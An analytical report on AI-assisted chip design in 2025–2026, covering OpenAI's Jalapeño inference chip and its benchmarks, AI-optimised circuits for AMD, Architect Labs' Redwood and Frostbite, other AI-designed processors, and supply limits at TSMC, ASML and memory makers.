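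Jalapeño's main die is about as large as a lithography machine can print in one piece, so the team couldn't make it bigger to fit more circuits. According to Tom's Hardware, AI optimisation allowed the engineers to fit in a circuit that would otherwise have been too large for its allotted space.

In October 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that the company's experts recognised the improvements as ones they could have made themselves, but that finding them by hand would have taken about another month, according to Exame's *IA da OpenAI encurta semanas de trabalho humano para horas*. On that account, the models saved time on known kinds of optimisation but found nothing the engineers couldn't have. The difference may not matter much for a project with a fixed tape-out date, because an improvement found a month late can't go into the chip.

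### Programming the chip

OpenAI's newest models arrived too late to help with the chip's original design, so OpenAI used them to write the new kernels that a new chip needs. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that AI-written kernels for selected parts of its open model GPT-OSS ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as versions by human experts. The parts were attention, which relates each token to earlier ones, and mixture-of-experts layers, which use only some of the model's parameters for each token.

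OpenAI cautions that this speed-up doesn't apply to the full model. For example, if the selected parts take half the running time and become 1.8 times as fast, they then take 0.5 ÷ 1.8 = 0.28 of the original total. The whole run takes 0.5 + 0.28 = 0.78 of the original time, so it is about 1.3 times as fast.

OpenAI's engineers had designed Jalapeño with AI programmers in mind. The chip has 64 slices, each of which pairs computing circuits with its own portion of memory. Software has to specify where to put each piece of data and when to fetch it. Writing this code is tedious for people, but testing it automatically is easy. A program can run thousands of variants, reject those that give wrong answers, and keep the fastest of the rest. OpenAI also built a simulator that predicts the hardware's speed to within 5%, so AI models can try out some ideas without using a chip.

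The team used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to get three open models running well on Jalapeño within two months. None had been in the original production plan. One of them, DeepSeek R1, uses a form of attention that OpenAI had never written kernels for. Shan and colleagues say Codex wrote these kernels without intervention from the kernel engineers. They also report that throughput more than doubled at some settings in less than two weeks. These gains come from using more of the chip's peak capacity and need no new hardware.

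However, the work is specific to this chip. If the next generation has a different number of cores or a different network, many of the best choices will change. The models will then have to search again, though presumably faster each time as they improve.

### How Jalapeño compares with Nvidia's chips

OpenAI tested Jalapeño on InferenceX, a public benchmark from SemiAnalysis that measures how quickly a system answers requests. It reported 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as two Nvidia systems of the Blackwell generation, the GB200 and the GB300. In the tests, each request had about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, and the throughput figures count both. The highest throughput and lowest delay for each model were as follows:

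| Model | Nvidia system | Tokens per second per kW, Jalapeño | Tokens per second per kW, Nvidia | Shortest time to answer, Jalapeño (s) | Shortest time to answer, Nvidia (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 85,448 | 44,960 | 1.03 | 1.80 |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 19,641 | 11,781 | 1.65 | 5.99 |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 18,195 | 11,862 | 1.56 | 5.31 |

A system can't reach its highest throughput and its highest speed per user in the same run, because high throughput requires serving many users at once, which makes each of them wait longer. OpenAI also advertised throughput more than 50 or even 100 times as high as Nvidia's. It obtained those ratios at the fastest rate per user that the Nvidia systems could reach, where their total throughput was about 1% of its peak. The figures in the table are a better guide to how much work each system can do.

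OpenAI calculated work per watt from each chip's rated power (700 watts for Jalapeño, 1,200 for the GB200 and 1,400 for the GB300) rather than from power measured during the runs. Jalapeño stayed at or below 550 watts, so its real efficiency was better than the table shows. The same may be true of Nvidia's chips, but OpenAI gave no measured power for them.

At 85,448 tokens per second per kilowatt on GPT-OSS, a site with 100 megawatts (100,000 kilowatts) of rated chip power would process 8.5 billion tokens per second with Jalapeño chips, against 4.5 billion with Nvidia's GB200 chips. The same electricity would do 90% more work. However, at 700 watts each, the site would need about 143,000 Jalapeño chips, compared with 83,000 GB200s. Each Jalapeño would process about 59,800 tokens per second, only 11% more than the GB200's 54,000.

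On the other two models, a single GB300 outperforms a single Jalapeño. DeepSeek R1 runs at about 16,500 tokens per second on the Nvidia chip and 13,700 on OpenAI's. Jalapeño's advantage is therefore its power efficiency, which suits OpenAI. Shan and colleagues say the company currently has more trouble getting electricity for data centres than money or floor space, and Ho named efficiency as the main aim in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's custom Jalapeno AI inference ASIC is for OpenAI’s internal use*. A buyer with plenty of electricity but few chips would benefit less.

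Rated chip power also leaves out the power used by the rest of the data centre. The 128 chips in a full Jalapeño system are rated at about 90 kilowatts in total, but the system draws around 160 kilowatts with its processors and switches. A site with 100 megawatts for complete systems could therefore hold about 80,000 chips, with a throughput of 4.8 billion tokens per second on GPT-OSS. Nvidia's systems need additional power too, and Jalapeño still leads in Shan and colleagues' main comparison, which counts all the power a data centre draws.

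The tests were only partly independent. OpenAI supplied all the numbers, and SemiAnalysis staff watched the benchmark runs in OpenAI's laboratory. They confirmed that the chip's answers to maths problems were about as accurate as those from Nvidia chips, so the chip didn't gain its speed by calculating less accurately. But they didn't run the complete benchmark, and they haven't seen results on their newer test of long, multi-step conversations, which is closer to the work AI agents do.

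They also consider Blackwell the wrong chip to compare Jalapeño with. Nvidia's newer Rubin chips use the same type of memory as Jalapeño and are made with a similar process, and Nvidia had begun shipping them while OpenAI still had only engineering samples. Against the best public Rubin results, Jalapeño still produced more output per megawatt, but about the same output per dollar. In these tests, the Rubin systems, but not Jalapeño, used a technique in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. In OpenAI's comparison on DeepSeek R1, Jalapeño's lead over a GB300 in throughput per kilowatt fell from 1.7 to 1.5 times when the GB300 used the technique, as ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports.

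Jalapeño is for inference only. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) notes that OpenAI still depends heavily on Nvidia and others to train new models. But each request Jalapeño answers frees GPU capacity that could be used for training. The chip can also run more copies of the models that write code and design circuits. These effects have barely begun, since OpenAI expects only a limited number of Jalapeño systems to be running by the end of 2026.

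### How much of the gain came from AI

Nobody has designed a version of Jalapeño without AI, so AI's contribution to the chip's performance can only be estimated. The area savings set a rough limit on one part of that contribution. If the models had shrunk every circuit on the chip by 13%, and the engineers had filled the freed space with more of these circuits, the chip would hold about 15% more of them. That is far below the 50–90% advantage in work per watt, and the actual savings covered only two types of unit.

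Much of the advantage probably comes from newer memory. Jalapeño can read 15.4 terabytes per second, while each chip in a GB300 system can read about 8. Jalapeño also has half the power rating, so its memory bandwidth per rated watt is almost four times as high. This helps inference a lot, because memory often limits how fast a model can generate text. OpenAI's engineers were right to adopt the new memory early, but the memory makers developed it.

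Jalapeño's architecture also saves time and power by keeping data close to the circuits that use them. A dedicated network carries the most common exchanges between slices. OpenAI credits AI with exploring implementations and optimising arithmetic within a design that engineers directed, and nobody has claimed that a model devised the architecture.

AI's largest contribution to the benchmark results may have been writing the kernels. The tests were run about three months after the first chips arrived, and the team had started with no software for them. Human programmers could have written good kernels eventually, but probably not for three unfamiliar models in that time. An unknown part of Jalapeño's measured lead in August therefore reflects how quickly OpenAI learned to use the chip. Nvidia's engineers can also use AI to write kernels, so that part of the lead may not last.

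For the design itself, the evidence suggests AI saved a fair amount of time and some chip area, while human decisions and newer components produced most of the efficiency. AI's effect here is larger than anyone has shown for AlphaChip, and the models OpenAI used in 2025 were much weaker than its current ones. Ho wouldn't promise nine months for future chips but expected AI to speed up their design. Whether such savings add up from one generation to the next depends on the returns to chip research as a whole.

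### The results on AMD's chips

OpenAI's work for AMD is interesting because a chip that a large company has refined for years is harder to optimise than a brand-new one. In November, OpenAI reported that one of its models had improved circuitry in AMD's flagship GPU by up to 14% in power, performance and area, compared with "heavily optimized" versions. It also reported that AMD had confirmed single-digit percentage gains in important blocks of its next flagship general-purpose processor.

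The model rewrote SystemVerilog RTL code for circuits that calculate, move data or control other circuits. Software from Synopsys then checked that each new version behaved like the old one, and estimated its power, speed and area. This is the same kind of task as AlphaEvolve's change to the TPU. OpenAI described the model's reasoning as equal to that of an expert chip architect, but the results cover only one part of an architect's work, rewriting a circuit to do the same job more efficiently.

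The 14% figure is hard to interpret because OpenAI didn't explain how it combined power, performance and area into one number, or which of them improved most. "Up to" also means that 14% was the best result, so other circuits gained less. The press soon turned the figure into a larger claim. Asianet Newsable's *Why Is AMD Stock Rising Overnight?*, for example, opened with the claim of a 14% improvement in AMD's flagship chip design.

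An improvement to one block improves the whole chip by much less. If a block uses a fifth of the chip's power and the model cuts that block's use by 14%, the chip uses 2.8% less. The percentage saving for an AI system would be smaller still, because memory, networking and cooling also need power. A chip could approach a 14% saving overall only if the model made similar improvements in nearly every block, and OpenAI has not claimed that.

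OpenAI described the GPU work as roughly a year of progress in less than five months, which, taken literally, is at least 2.4 times the normal rate. OpenAI did not publish how much AMD's engineers usually improve the same circuits in a year, or how many people and how much computing power each approach required, all of which would be needed to check the claim. The comparison also covers only the refinement of RTL code. AMD's GPUs improve from year to year through new manufacturing processes, faster memory and new architectures as well, and the model did not speed those up.

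AMD's own behaviour is better evidence. OpenAI says AMD has already included some of the changes in a design it sent for manufacturing and has added others to the files for future versions. A faulty circuit in a flagship chip would be very expensive, so AMD's engineers presumably checked the changes carefully. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, also said publicly that she was proud of the results.

But AMD is not a neutral judge. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to install six gigawatts of AMD's GPUs, and AMD gave it the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares as it buys the chips and AMD's share price reaches certain levels (OpenAI, 2025). So both companies gain when investors think well of AMD's chips. OpenAI did not identify the model it used, and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* noted that it is unclear whether this was an unmodified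 version of GPT. Other researchers can't repeat the experiment because they don't have access to the model or AMD's circuits.

### GPT-Synopsys

OpenAI now wants to sell this kind of help to other chip companies. Synopsys (2026) announced on 30 September that it and OpenAI would develop GPT-Synopsys, a model specialised in chip design. Most existing chip-design agents are general-purpose models connected to design software, whereas GPT-Synopsys would learn to run Synopsys's tools, interpret their reports and improve a design over many attempts, as an experienced engineer does.

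Engineers would give the model a goal, such as lower power or a circuit that meets its timing limits, and review the finished work. According to the announcement, reprinted in Investing News Network's *OpenAI and Synopsys Announce GPT-Synopsys*, OpenAI will license the tools for training and host the model, and the companies will share the revenue. They promise not to train the model on customers' designs. Some chip companies have begun early trials, but according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design*, the announcement gives no release date or price.

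The tools are valuable for training because they give reliable feedback. A model can propose a circuit, learn whether it works and how much area it uses, and try again without waiting for a person to evaluate it. This works less well at earlier stages of design. Software can prove that two circuits behave identically, but it can't determine whether customers will want the chip or whether next year's AI models will run well on it.

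If GPT-Synopsys succeeds, many companies could make gains like AMD's, including Nvidia and others that supply OpenAI. OpenAI would benefit from better chips whoever designed them. Even if each chip improved by only a few per cent, the combined effect on the world's supply of compute could be much larger than Jalapeño's.

### The test on two RISC-V cores

Production chips are a poor way to compare models because each project is different and most of the details are secret, so OpenAI also tested five of its models on two small open-source processors, PicoRV32 and Ibex. Both are 32-bit cores based on RISC-V, a free standard for processor instructions. PicoRV32 is a compact core meant for FPGAs, and Ibex is the processor inside OpenTitan, an open-source security chip.

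In the first task, each model received a core's RTL code and had to increase the number of instructions it could carry out per second. That number depends on two things:

instructions per second = instructions per clock tick × clock ticks per second

Improving either a core's instructions per tick or its clock speed can harm the other. A core that completes 0.5 instructions per tick at 100 million ticks per second carries out 50 million instructions per second. If a redesign raises instructions per tick to 0.8 but slows the clock to 50 million ticks per second, the core carries out only 40 million instructions per second.

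OpenAI first simulated each redesigned core to check whether its outputs were correct. A design scored zero if it failed this check or took up more than 16 times the original area. For the other designs, OpenAI measured instructions per clock tick on several programs that the models had not seen, and took the geometric mean (for two programs, the square root of the product of their results). It then multiplied this mean by the circuit's maximum clock speed, as estimated by Yosys, an open-source design tool.

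The best result on each core under these rules counted as 1.0. If the best design reached 120 million instructions per second, one that reached 60 million would score 0.5. Failed runs counted as zero in the average, so reliability also affected the score. A model that scored 0.5 in one run and produced a broken core in the next would average 0.25.

With about 112,000 tokens per run, GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average on both cores, and GPT-6.1 Sol beat the older GPT-5.6 Sol on both. Since the token budget was the same, this suggests that models are still getting better at chip design.

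In the second task, the models received written requirements and templates showing how the core connects to the rest of the system, but not the original design, so they had to work out the internal structure themselves. At the same budget, all five models scored higher on this task than on the first, for both cores. GPT-6.2 Astra's gain was larger on Ibex. Across both tasks and all token budgets, OpenAI scored 9,881 runs.

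Starting from nothing was easier than improving a working core, partly because, according to OpenAI, the models could leave out features of the originals, such as performance counters and some additional instructions. These features do little for speed on the test programs, but real users may need them, and removing them from a commercial processor would make it a different product.

The area limit was also loose enough to allow a version of PicoRV32 ten times its original size, which would defeat the purpose of a core designed to be small. OpenAI says the test would be more representative if it required the missing features, set a tighter area limit, and checked timing after physical layout, when the real wire lengths are known. Both cores are also tiny compared with an AI accelerator. A score of 1.0 represents the best throughput OpenAI observed, so the scores don't measure how the models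 compare with experienced engineers.

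## Redwood: an AI accelerator designed from a written specification

Redwood is an accelerator for running language models in robots, drones and other devices with limited power. Architect Labs, a start-up in Palo Alto, presented it in August 2026. The company says that two people wrote the specification and an AI system did the rest of the design. If so, people did much less of the work than on Jalapeño. But Jalapeño is a manufactured chip, while Redwood runs only on an FPGA. Redwood's claimed advantage over Nvidia's hardware is a projection.

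### What people wrote and what the system generated

The company's paper, *Redwood* (2026), starts from a problem that AlphaChip's inventors also raised. Designers have to guess what future AI models will look like, so they hedge with chips that are more general than necessary and therefore less efficient. Architect Labs wants to make design fast enough for chips to keep up with changes in the workload.

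The system turned the two architects' high-level specification into RTL code, a performance model that predicts the chip's speed, tests, formal proofs, firmware and kernels in under two weeks. The paper claims that nobody intervened below the level of the specification. When the specification changed, the system checked the new version and had it running on hardware within 48 hours. Such quick revisions may be more useful than the quick initial design, because they let architects try a decision on working hardware and then reverse it.

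A Russian news article, *ИИ сам спроектировал чип для ИИ*, describes Redwood's design. The chip consists of identical tiles, each of which does part of the work and passes its data to a neighbour instead of returning it to shared memory. A built-in timer sets the schedule for the kernels. For some blocks, the AI system wrote several versions with different control logic and data paths, then compared their area and timing.

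The two weeks don't include writing the specification, which involves some of the hardest decisions. Architect Labs co-founder Ebrahim Hussain told Reuters in June that customers struggle more with finding an architecture for their workload than with layout, according to The Star's *Architect Labs raises $24 million to take on Broadcom* (2026). For Redwood, people still did at least the high-level part of finding the architecture. The company also had about 18 employees, split between machine learning and hardware, so a good deal of human expertise presumably went into the system before it started on Redwood.

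### How the system checked the design

The system wrote its tests in UVM, a standard framework that feeds a circuit large numbers of varied inputs and compares its outputs with the expected ones. Architect Labs reports that every block reached 95% coverage. Coverage is the share of the code, and of a list of situations, that the tests have exercised. If the list for a memory controller has 200 entries, such as two requests arriving on the same clock tick, 95% coverage means the tests produced 190 of them. Coverage doesn't measure the share of errors found, and a serious error could remain in the other ten situations or in one missing from the list.

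The same system wrote the circuit and the tests, so it could misread the specification and build the same mistake into both, and the circuit would still pass. Formal proofs have a similar weakness, because the property they prove may not be the one the architects meant.

Running the design on an FPGA is a good additional check, since all the blocks have to work together on a real model. Architect Labs says the first RTL version it moved from simulation to the FPGA showed no errors. That would be impressive for a human team too, though we have only the company's word for it.

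### From an FPGA to a manufactured chip

An FPGA contains many small logic elements joined by programmable switches. Loading a design sets the switches, so the same FPGA can be a processor and later an AI accelerator. An FPGA runs a design far faster than a simulator does, which makes it practical to test whole language models. Engineers can also fix a mistake by loading a corrected design, which they can't do with a finished chip.

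The switches take up space and slow the signals down, so an FPGA usually needs more power and a lower clock speed than a chip with fixed circuits. An FPGA can confirm that Redwood's logic works, but Redwood's speed and power use as a manufactured chip depend on a physical layout that does not exist yet. In June, after Architect Labs had announced its plans but before it announced Redwood, ETN's *Voiko piirin suunnitella kokonaan tekoälyllä?* listed the steps every modern chip still has to go through, including timing analysis, physical design, signal-integrity checks, power modelling and the foundry's manufacturing rules. An AI system can operate the tools for these steps, but the steps are still required.

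Redwood had not been taped out by September 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon*, and news coverage up to late November mentions no tape-out since. Architect Labs says it is preparing a version for manufacture at TSMC.

### The measurements and the projection

Architect Labs compared Redwood with Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and similar devices. Both ran Qwen3 0.6B, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. The FPGA version is called Redwood Nano.

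| | Redwood Nano on an FPGA (measured) | Jetson Orin Nano (measured) | Redwood on Samsung's 8 nm process (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock speed | 250 MHz | 1,020 MHz | 1,020 MHz (inferred below) |
| Tokens per second | 12.1 | 28 | 49 |
| Power | – | 2.59 W | 1.335 W |

In the only direct measurement, Redwood was less than half as fast as the Nvidia device. The company's headline claim of 1.75 times the throughput and 3.4 times the performance per watt comes from the estimate in the last column. Buntz (2026), in *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano*, explains that Architect Labs calibrated this estimate with FPGA measurements.

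The throughput figure appears to be the FPGA result multiplied by the ratio of the two clock speeds:

12.1 × 1,020 ÷ 250 = 49.4 tokens per second

So the projection seems to assume that a manufactured Redwood would run at the Jetson's clock speed, and that everything in it would speed up by the same factor of about four. Architect Labs actually found that Redwood does about 1.75 times as much work per clock tick as the Jetson on this model. That is a respectable result for two weeks' work, but a chip's speed also depends on how many ticks per second it can run.

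If throughput scales with clock speed, Redwood would need to run at about 580 MHz to match the Jetson's 28 tokens per second. Whether it can run much faster than that won't be clear until the chip is laid out. A later Architect Labs processor, Frostbite, reached 800 MHz in early synthesis (the translation of RTL code into logic gates) but only 500 MHz in the final layout, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*. If Redwood's clock speed fell by the same proportion from 1,020 MHz, it would generate about 31 tokens per second and lose most of its throughput lead over the Jetson.

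Memory is a bigger problem, because a faster clock in the chip doesn't speed up the memory outside it. If each of the model's parameters takes up one byte, reading them all for every token requires about 7 gigabytes per second at 12.1 tokens per second, and about 29 at 49. Suppose the FPGA version spends half its time waiting for memory and the new chip gets memory of the same speed. Computing each token would then take an eighth of the original total time instead of half, but the wait would be just as long, so the chip would manage only about 19 tokens per second. Architect Labs could avoid this by fitting faster memory, which would use more power. Apex Compute, which also runs language models on an FPGA, describes memory bandwidth as the main limit on its design.

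The power figures are even harder to judge. Redwood's 1.335 W must be an estimate, since there is no chip to measure. The Jetson's 2.59 W was measured, but Apex Compute lists 7 W for the same module in its own comparison. The two companies ran different models and may have counted different parts of the module. If Redwood's figure excludes something the Jetson's includes, such as the memory, the real advantage is smaller than a factor of 3.4.

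Nvidia will also have a newer product out before Redwood reaches customers. Buntz reports that the Jetson Orin Nano 2, due in the first half of 2027, should have twice the inference performance of the current Super version, or use 40% less power for the same performance. On Nvidia's figures, Redwood's projected advantage in performance per watt would fall from 3.4 times to about 2 times. That would still be useful if the rest of the projection held up.

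### The experiment in self-improvement

Architect Labs also connected Qwen3, running on Redwood, to its design system and had the model look for improvements to the operations it was running on. The model found several possible improvements to the circuits' timing and the kernels. The company says Qwen helped design the next generation of Redwood in this way, and calls this an early step toward recursive self-improvement.

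The description fits in one sense, since a model did help improve the hardware it runs on. But the improvements would only let Redwood run the same model faster or with less power. They wouldn't make the model better at designing chips. The model was also one component of a system that had already designed a complete accelerator without it, and nobody outside the company knows how much the model added.

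Redwood itself contributed very little, because the same model on an ordinary GPU would have made much the same suggestions, probably sooner. The smallest Qwen3 model runs at 12.1 tokens per second on the FPGA, and at that speed a 10,000-token proposal takes almost 14 minutes. The experiment therefore fails Yudkowsky's test for self-improvement, since the work would have gone faster on old hardware.

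A more convincing experiment would run for several rounds. Engineers would put the model's changes into Redwood, run the model on the improved version, and measure whether the model then found more improvements in the same time. The Redwood paper does not claim to have completed such a loop. Google's AlphaEvolve arguably went further in 2025, because Google intended to manufacture the TPU circuit that AlphaEvolve had changed.

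### Other processors designed largely by AI

Several other teams have given AI most of the work on a processor. Their projects differ in size, in what people contributed, and in how close the design came to being a chip:

| Design | What it is | What people provided | Furthest stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood | Accelerator for small language models | High-level specification | FPGA |
| VerCore | Simple RISC-V processor | Short list of requirements | Layout |
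| VerTQ | Accelerator for language models | A research paper | FPGA |
| Frostbite | General-purpose processor with a new instruction set | Workloads and scoring criteria | Layout |
| *AI with Authority* | Small neural network in hardware | Direction throughout | Tape-out |
| QiMeng's first processor | Simple RISC-V processor | Examples of inputs and outputs | Manufactured chip |

The start-up Verkor's AI agent designed the VerCore processor in 12 hours in December 2025. Kundu reports in *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* that the agent started from a specification and produced the layout file that a foundry would receive. VerCore can run Linux, but it starts one instruction at a time, strictly in order, while a laptop processor starts several at once and rearranges them to avoid waiting. Designing such a simple core is a standard exercise for engineering students,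 and language models' training data includes many examples.

The abstract of the paper on Verkor's second project, reproduced by ScienceToStartup, describes a system that is built on newer models from April 2026 and can handle tasks 80 times as large. The system designed an accelerator called VerTQ, starting from a research paper on TurboQuant, a method for compressing the data that a language model keeps about earlier tokens. VerTQ has 5,129 floating-point units and ran on an FPGA at 125 MHz, half Redwood's clock speed. VerTQ and Redwood came from different companies and different systems, and both are evidence that AI can now produce the working logic of an accelerator.

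*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person took a design to tape-out in five weeks of evenings and weekends. The designer directed a group of AI agents, using only consumer products, and submitted a small network to a community shuttle, a manufacturing run in which many people share the cost by putting their designs on the same wafers. The agents also helped verify each layer, from the application down to the circuit. The project provides little evidence about whether AI can design a large accelerator, but it suggests that one person with AI agents can now do work that used to take a team of experts years.

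QiMeng, a project at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had a chip manufactured before any of these designs existed. In 2023 its researchers described a 32-bit RISC-V processor that their program had generated in about five hours. The program built up the logic from examples of inputs and correct outputs, rather than writing RTL code as a language model would. These examples were available because people had already defined what each RISC-V instruction does. The chip, made in an old 65-nanometre process, ran Linux about as fast as an Intel 486 from the early 1990s. An AI-designed processor has therefore already worked in silicon, and Redwood's advance, if Architect Labs manufactures it, would be to compete with current products.

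For Frostbite, a chip Architect Labs presented in November 2026, AI agents did the part of the job that people did on Redwood. According to Hardwareluxx's *Frostbite*, the team chose the workloads and the criteria for judging them. The agents then read research papers, compared architectures and developed the instruction set, compiler and circuits together. The agents settled on interaction nets, which represent a program as a graph and run it by replacing pairs of connected nodes step by step. The pairs never overlap, so the chip can process many at once without checking which instructions depend on which.

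In simulation, a cluster of four Frostbite tiles delivered 4.59 times the performance per watt of a conventional core of similar size. The ratio was 6.02 on the ten workloads that the agents had used to tune the design and 3.83 on the 15 they had not used. The 3.83 figure is a better guide to how Frostbite would perform on new programs, although individual results among those 15 ranged from 1.15 to 23.12. Architect Labs says it can't name the conventional core for legal reasons, so others can't repeat the comparison. The core is also fairly simple, and tests against more advanced processors are still to come.

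The agents' first plan for Frostbite was a 141-page document. The team deleted it after the agents had generated the first RTL code, because many of its numbers were physically impossible. Later versions of the specification used a formal language that software can check for contradictions and gaps. Only tests on a manufactured chip can show whether the power and speed numbers are now right, and Architect Labs has given no date for one.

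## Fabrication at TSMC and the limits on turning designs into chips

OpenAI handed over Jalapeño's design in November 2025 and got the first chips back in May 2026. TSMC and its suppliers did the work during those six months, and better AI design tools would not have shortened it much. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, TSMC has the vast majority of the world's capacity at 3 nanometres, the process Jalapeño uses. (The number marks a generation of the process and no longer measures any part of the chip. Smaller numbers mean newer generations with smaller, more efficient circuits.) TSMC's factories and suppliers therefore largely determine how quickly new designs add to the supply of compute.

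### From masks to finished chips

The foundry first makes the masks. An electron beam writes each layer's pattern onto a plate, and technicians inspect and repair the plate because any flaw would appear on every chip. The pattern is an enlarged, distorted version of the circuit. Light blurs details this small, so software adjusts the shapes in advance so that the image on the wafer comes close to what the designers drew.

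Machines then build the chip on the wafer layer by layer. Each step has to finish before the next can start, so this takes months. Extra machines let a fab work on more wafers at once and shorten the queues, but don't speed up the steps themselves.

Large chips are harder to make without faults. In Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*, an estimate from a photograph puts Jalapeño's main die at about 840 square millimetres, close to the 858 that a lithography machine can print at once. About 60 whole dies of that size fit on a standard 300-millimetre wafer. A simple model gives the share without faults (the yield):

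yield = e^(−die area × defects per unit of area)

If a process leaves one fatal defect per ten square centimetres, the yield is e^(−0.84), or 43%, so about 26 of the 60 dies are perfect. Designers usually include spare circuits, which lets them sell many of the others with the faulty parts switched off.

The good dies go on to packaging. TSMC's method is called CoWoS, for "chip on wafer on substrate". Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* describes how CoWoS places the logic die and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon full of short, densely packed wires. Conventional packaging can't fit enough connections between the logic die and the memory. Jalapeño's package appears to hold six HBM stacks.

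Technicians then test the complete package, which is taking longer with each generation of chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*, Nvidia's Blackwell chips reportedly need three to four times as much testing time as its earlier Hopper chips, and Rubin chips could need up to seven times as much. At that upper limit, a test station that handled 700 Hopper chips a day would handle only 100 Rubin chips.

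Memory is the largest component expense for the main AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that its share of component spending rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, when packaging made up 15% and logic dies only 13–14%. An AI that made every logic die 10% cheaper would therefore cut component spending by about 1.4%, although a smaller or better circuit can also improve speed and power use.

The same figures show that a price rise would do little to reduce demand. TSMC is reportedly considering raising prices in 2027 by up to 20% for CoWoS and 5–10% for advanced wafers, though it has not confirmed this. Even both maximum increases together would raise the component cost of a typical AI chip by only about 4.4%.

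### Second versions

Many chips have to go through part of this process twice. Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a survey with 604 participants, found that checking the design takes about half of project time and that most projects run late. It reports that only 5% of those working on ASICs and similar chips achieved first-silicon success in 2026, down from 14.4% in 2024. First-silicon success means that the first manufactured version was good enough to go into production. Siemens sells verification software and benefits from making the problem look serious, but the drop is too large to dismiss easily.

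A second version doesn't always need a complete new set of masks. If the fault is in the wiring, engineers can often fix it by changing a few upper layers, and fabs sometimes keep half-finished wafers for this purpose. A fault in the logic gates underneath requires starting again with a blank wafer. The revised version can also include improvements, as Jalapeño's B0 did.

AI may save chip designers the most manufacturing time by reducing how often a chip needs a second version. Jalapeño took nine months from the first RTL code to tape-out and six more to the first chips, or 15 in total. If AI had cut the nine months to one, the total would have been seven. But if the hurried design had then needed a complete second version, another six months in the factory would have brought the total to at least 13 months and erased most of the gain.

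### Lithography machines, memory and power

The finest layers of a leading-edge chip need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV lithography machines (IBTimes, *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030*, 2026). It sold 17 of them for €4.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an average of about €240 million each, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). ASML planned to make about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026, up from 44 in 2025. It plans to increase capacity by 30% in each of the next two years, to roughly 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028, but still expects that to be too few.

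Faster EUV machines can also raise output. ASML's current model exposes 230 wafers per hour, and one due in early 2027 will expose up to 260. If a chip needs 20 EUV exposures, the current machine can complete the EUV work on at most 11.5 wafers per hour and the new one on 13. ASML also sells upgrades that make installed machines faster, which can add capacity sooner than a new machine or fab would.

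Memory makers depend on ASML too. They accounted for 46% of its machine sales in that quarter, and ASML expects its memory-related sales to rise by about 75% in 2026. Each HBM stack sits on a base die that controls it. Some of these base dies use TSMC's 3-nanometre process, according to *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), so a shortage of logic wafers can also hold up memory.

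Fabs need a constant supply of electricity, gases and chemicals. In April, during a crisis in the Middle East, TSMC told investors that it had reserves of materials such as helium and hydrogen from suppliers in several regions. It also said that, according to the Taiwanese government, the island's supply of liquefied natural gas for power was secure "through at least May". TSMC didn't expect any disruption, but the government's assurance covered only about a month and a half, which shows how much the main source of AI chips depends on imported fuel.

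The finished chips also need electricity, usually much more than data centres can get quickly. A power shortage can leave chips unused in a warehouse, even though it doesn't reduce the number TSMC makes. Shan and colleagues remark that OpenAI has more trouble finding electricity than money, which suggests that power was still an important limit in 2026.

### Which shortage limited supply in 2026

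In 2025 the main limits on AI chip production were packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and HBM by value, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. AI companies could get more logic wafers by outbidding phone makers, but other buyers had little packaging capacity or HBM to give up. Epoch AI derived these shares from chip sales, specifications and assumed yields, but the gap is far too wide for errors in those assumptions to explain it.

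Wafers became scarce in 2026 too. TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a process once it reaches its target, but in April it announced three additional fabs for its 3-nanometre process, which was already more than three years old. In September, Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that TSMC's two newest processes and its packaging were all in short supply, with Nvidia and Apple taking most of the capacity.

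Memory was probably the tightest limit in 2026, but packaging and 3-nanometre wafers were nearly as tight, so relieving only one of them would have added few chips. *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* (techsoda, 2026) argues that HBM had replaced packaging as the limit. It cites a projection by the research firm TrendForce that the shortfall in CoWoS would shrink from about 20% early in the year to 10% by the end. But in July TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, still called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*), and the reports of price rises came in October.

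Lithography may be the next constraint. *Semiconductor Supply Chain Bottlenecks*, 2ooks's notes on an interview with SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel, gives 2028–2030 as the period when EUV machines become the main bottleneck. Patel estimates that a gigawatt of AI chips requires about 3.5 EUV machines. The roughly 700 machines that should exist by 2030 would then support at most 200 gigawatts, and less in practice because phones and other products also need some of them.

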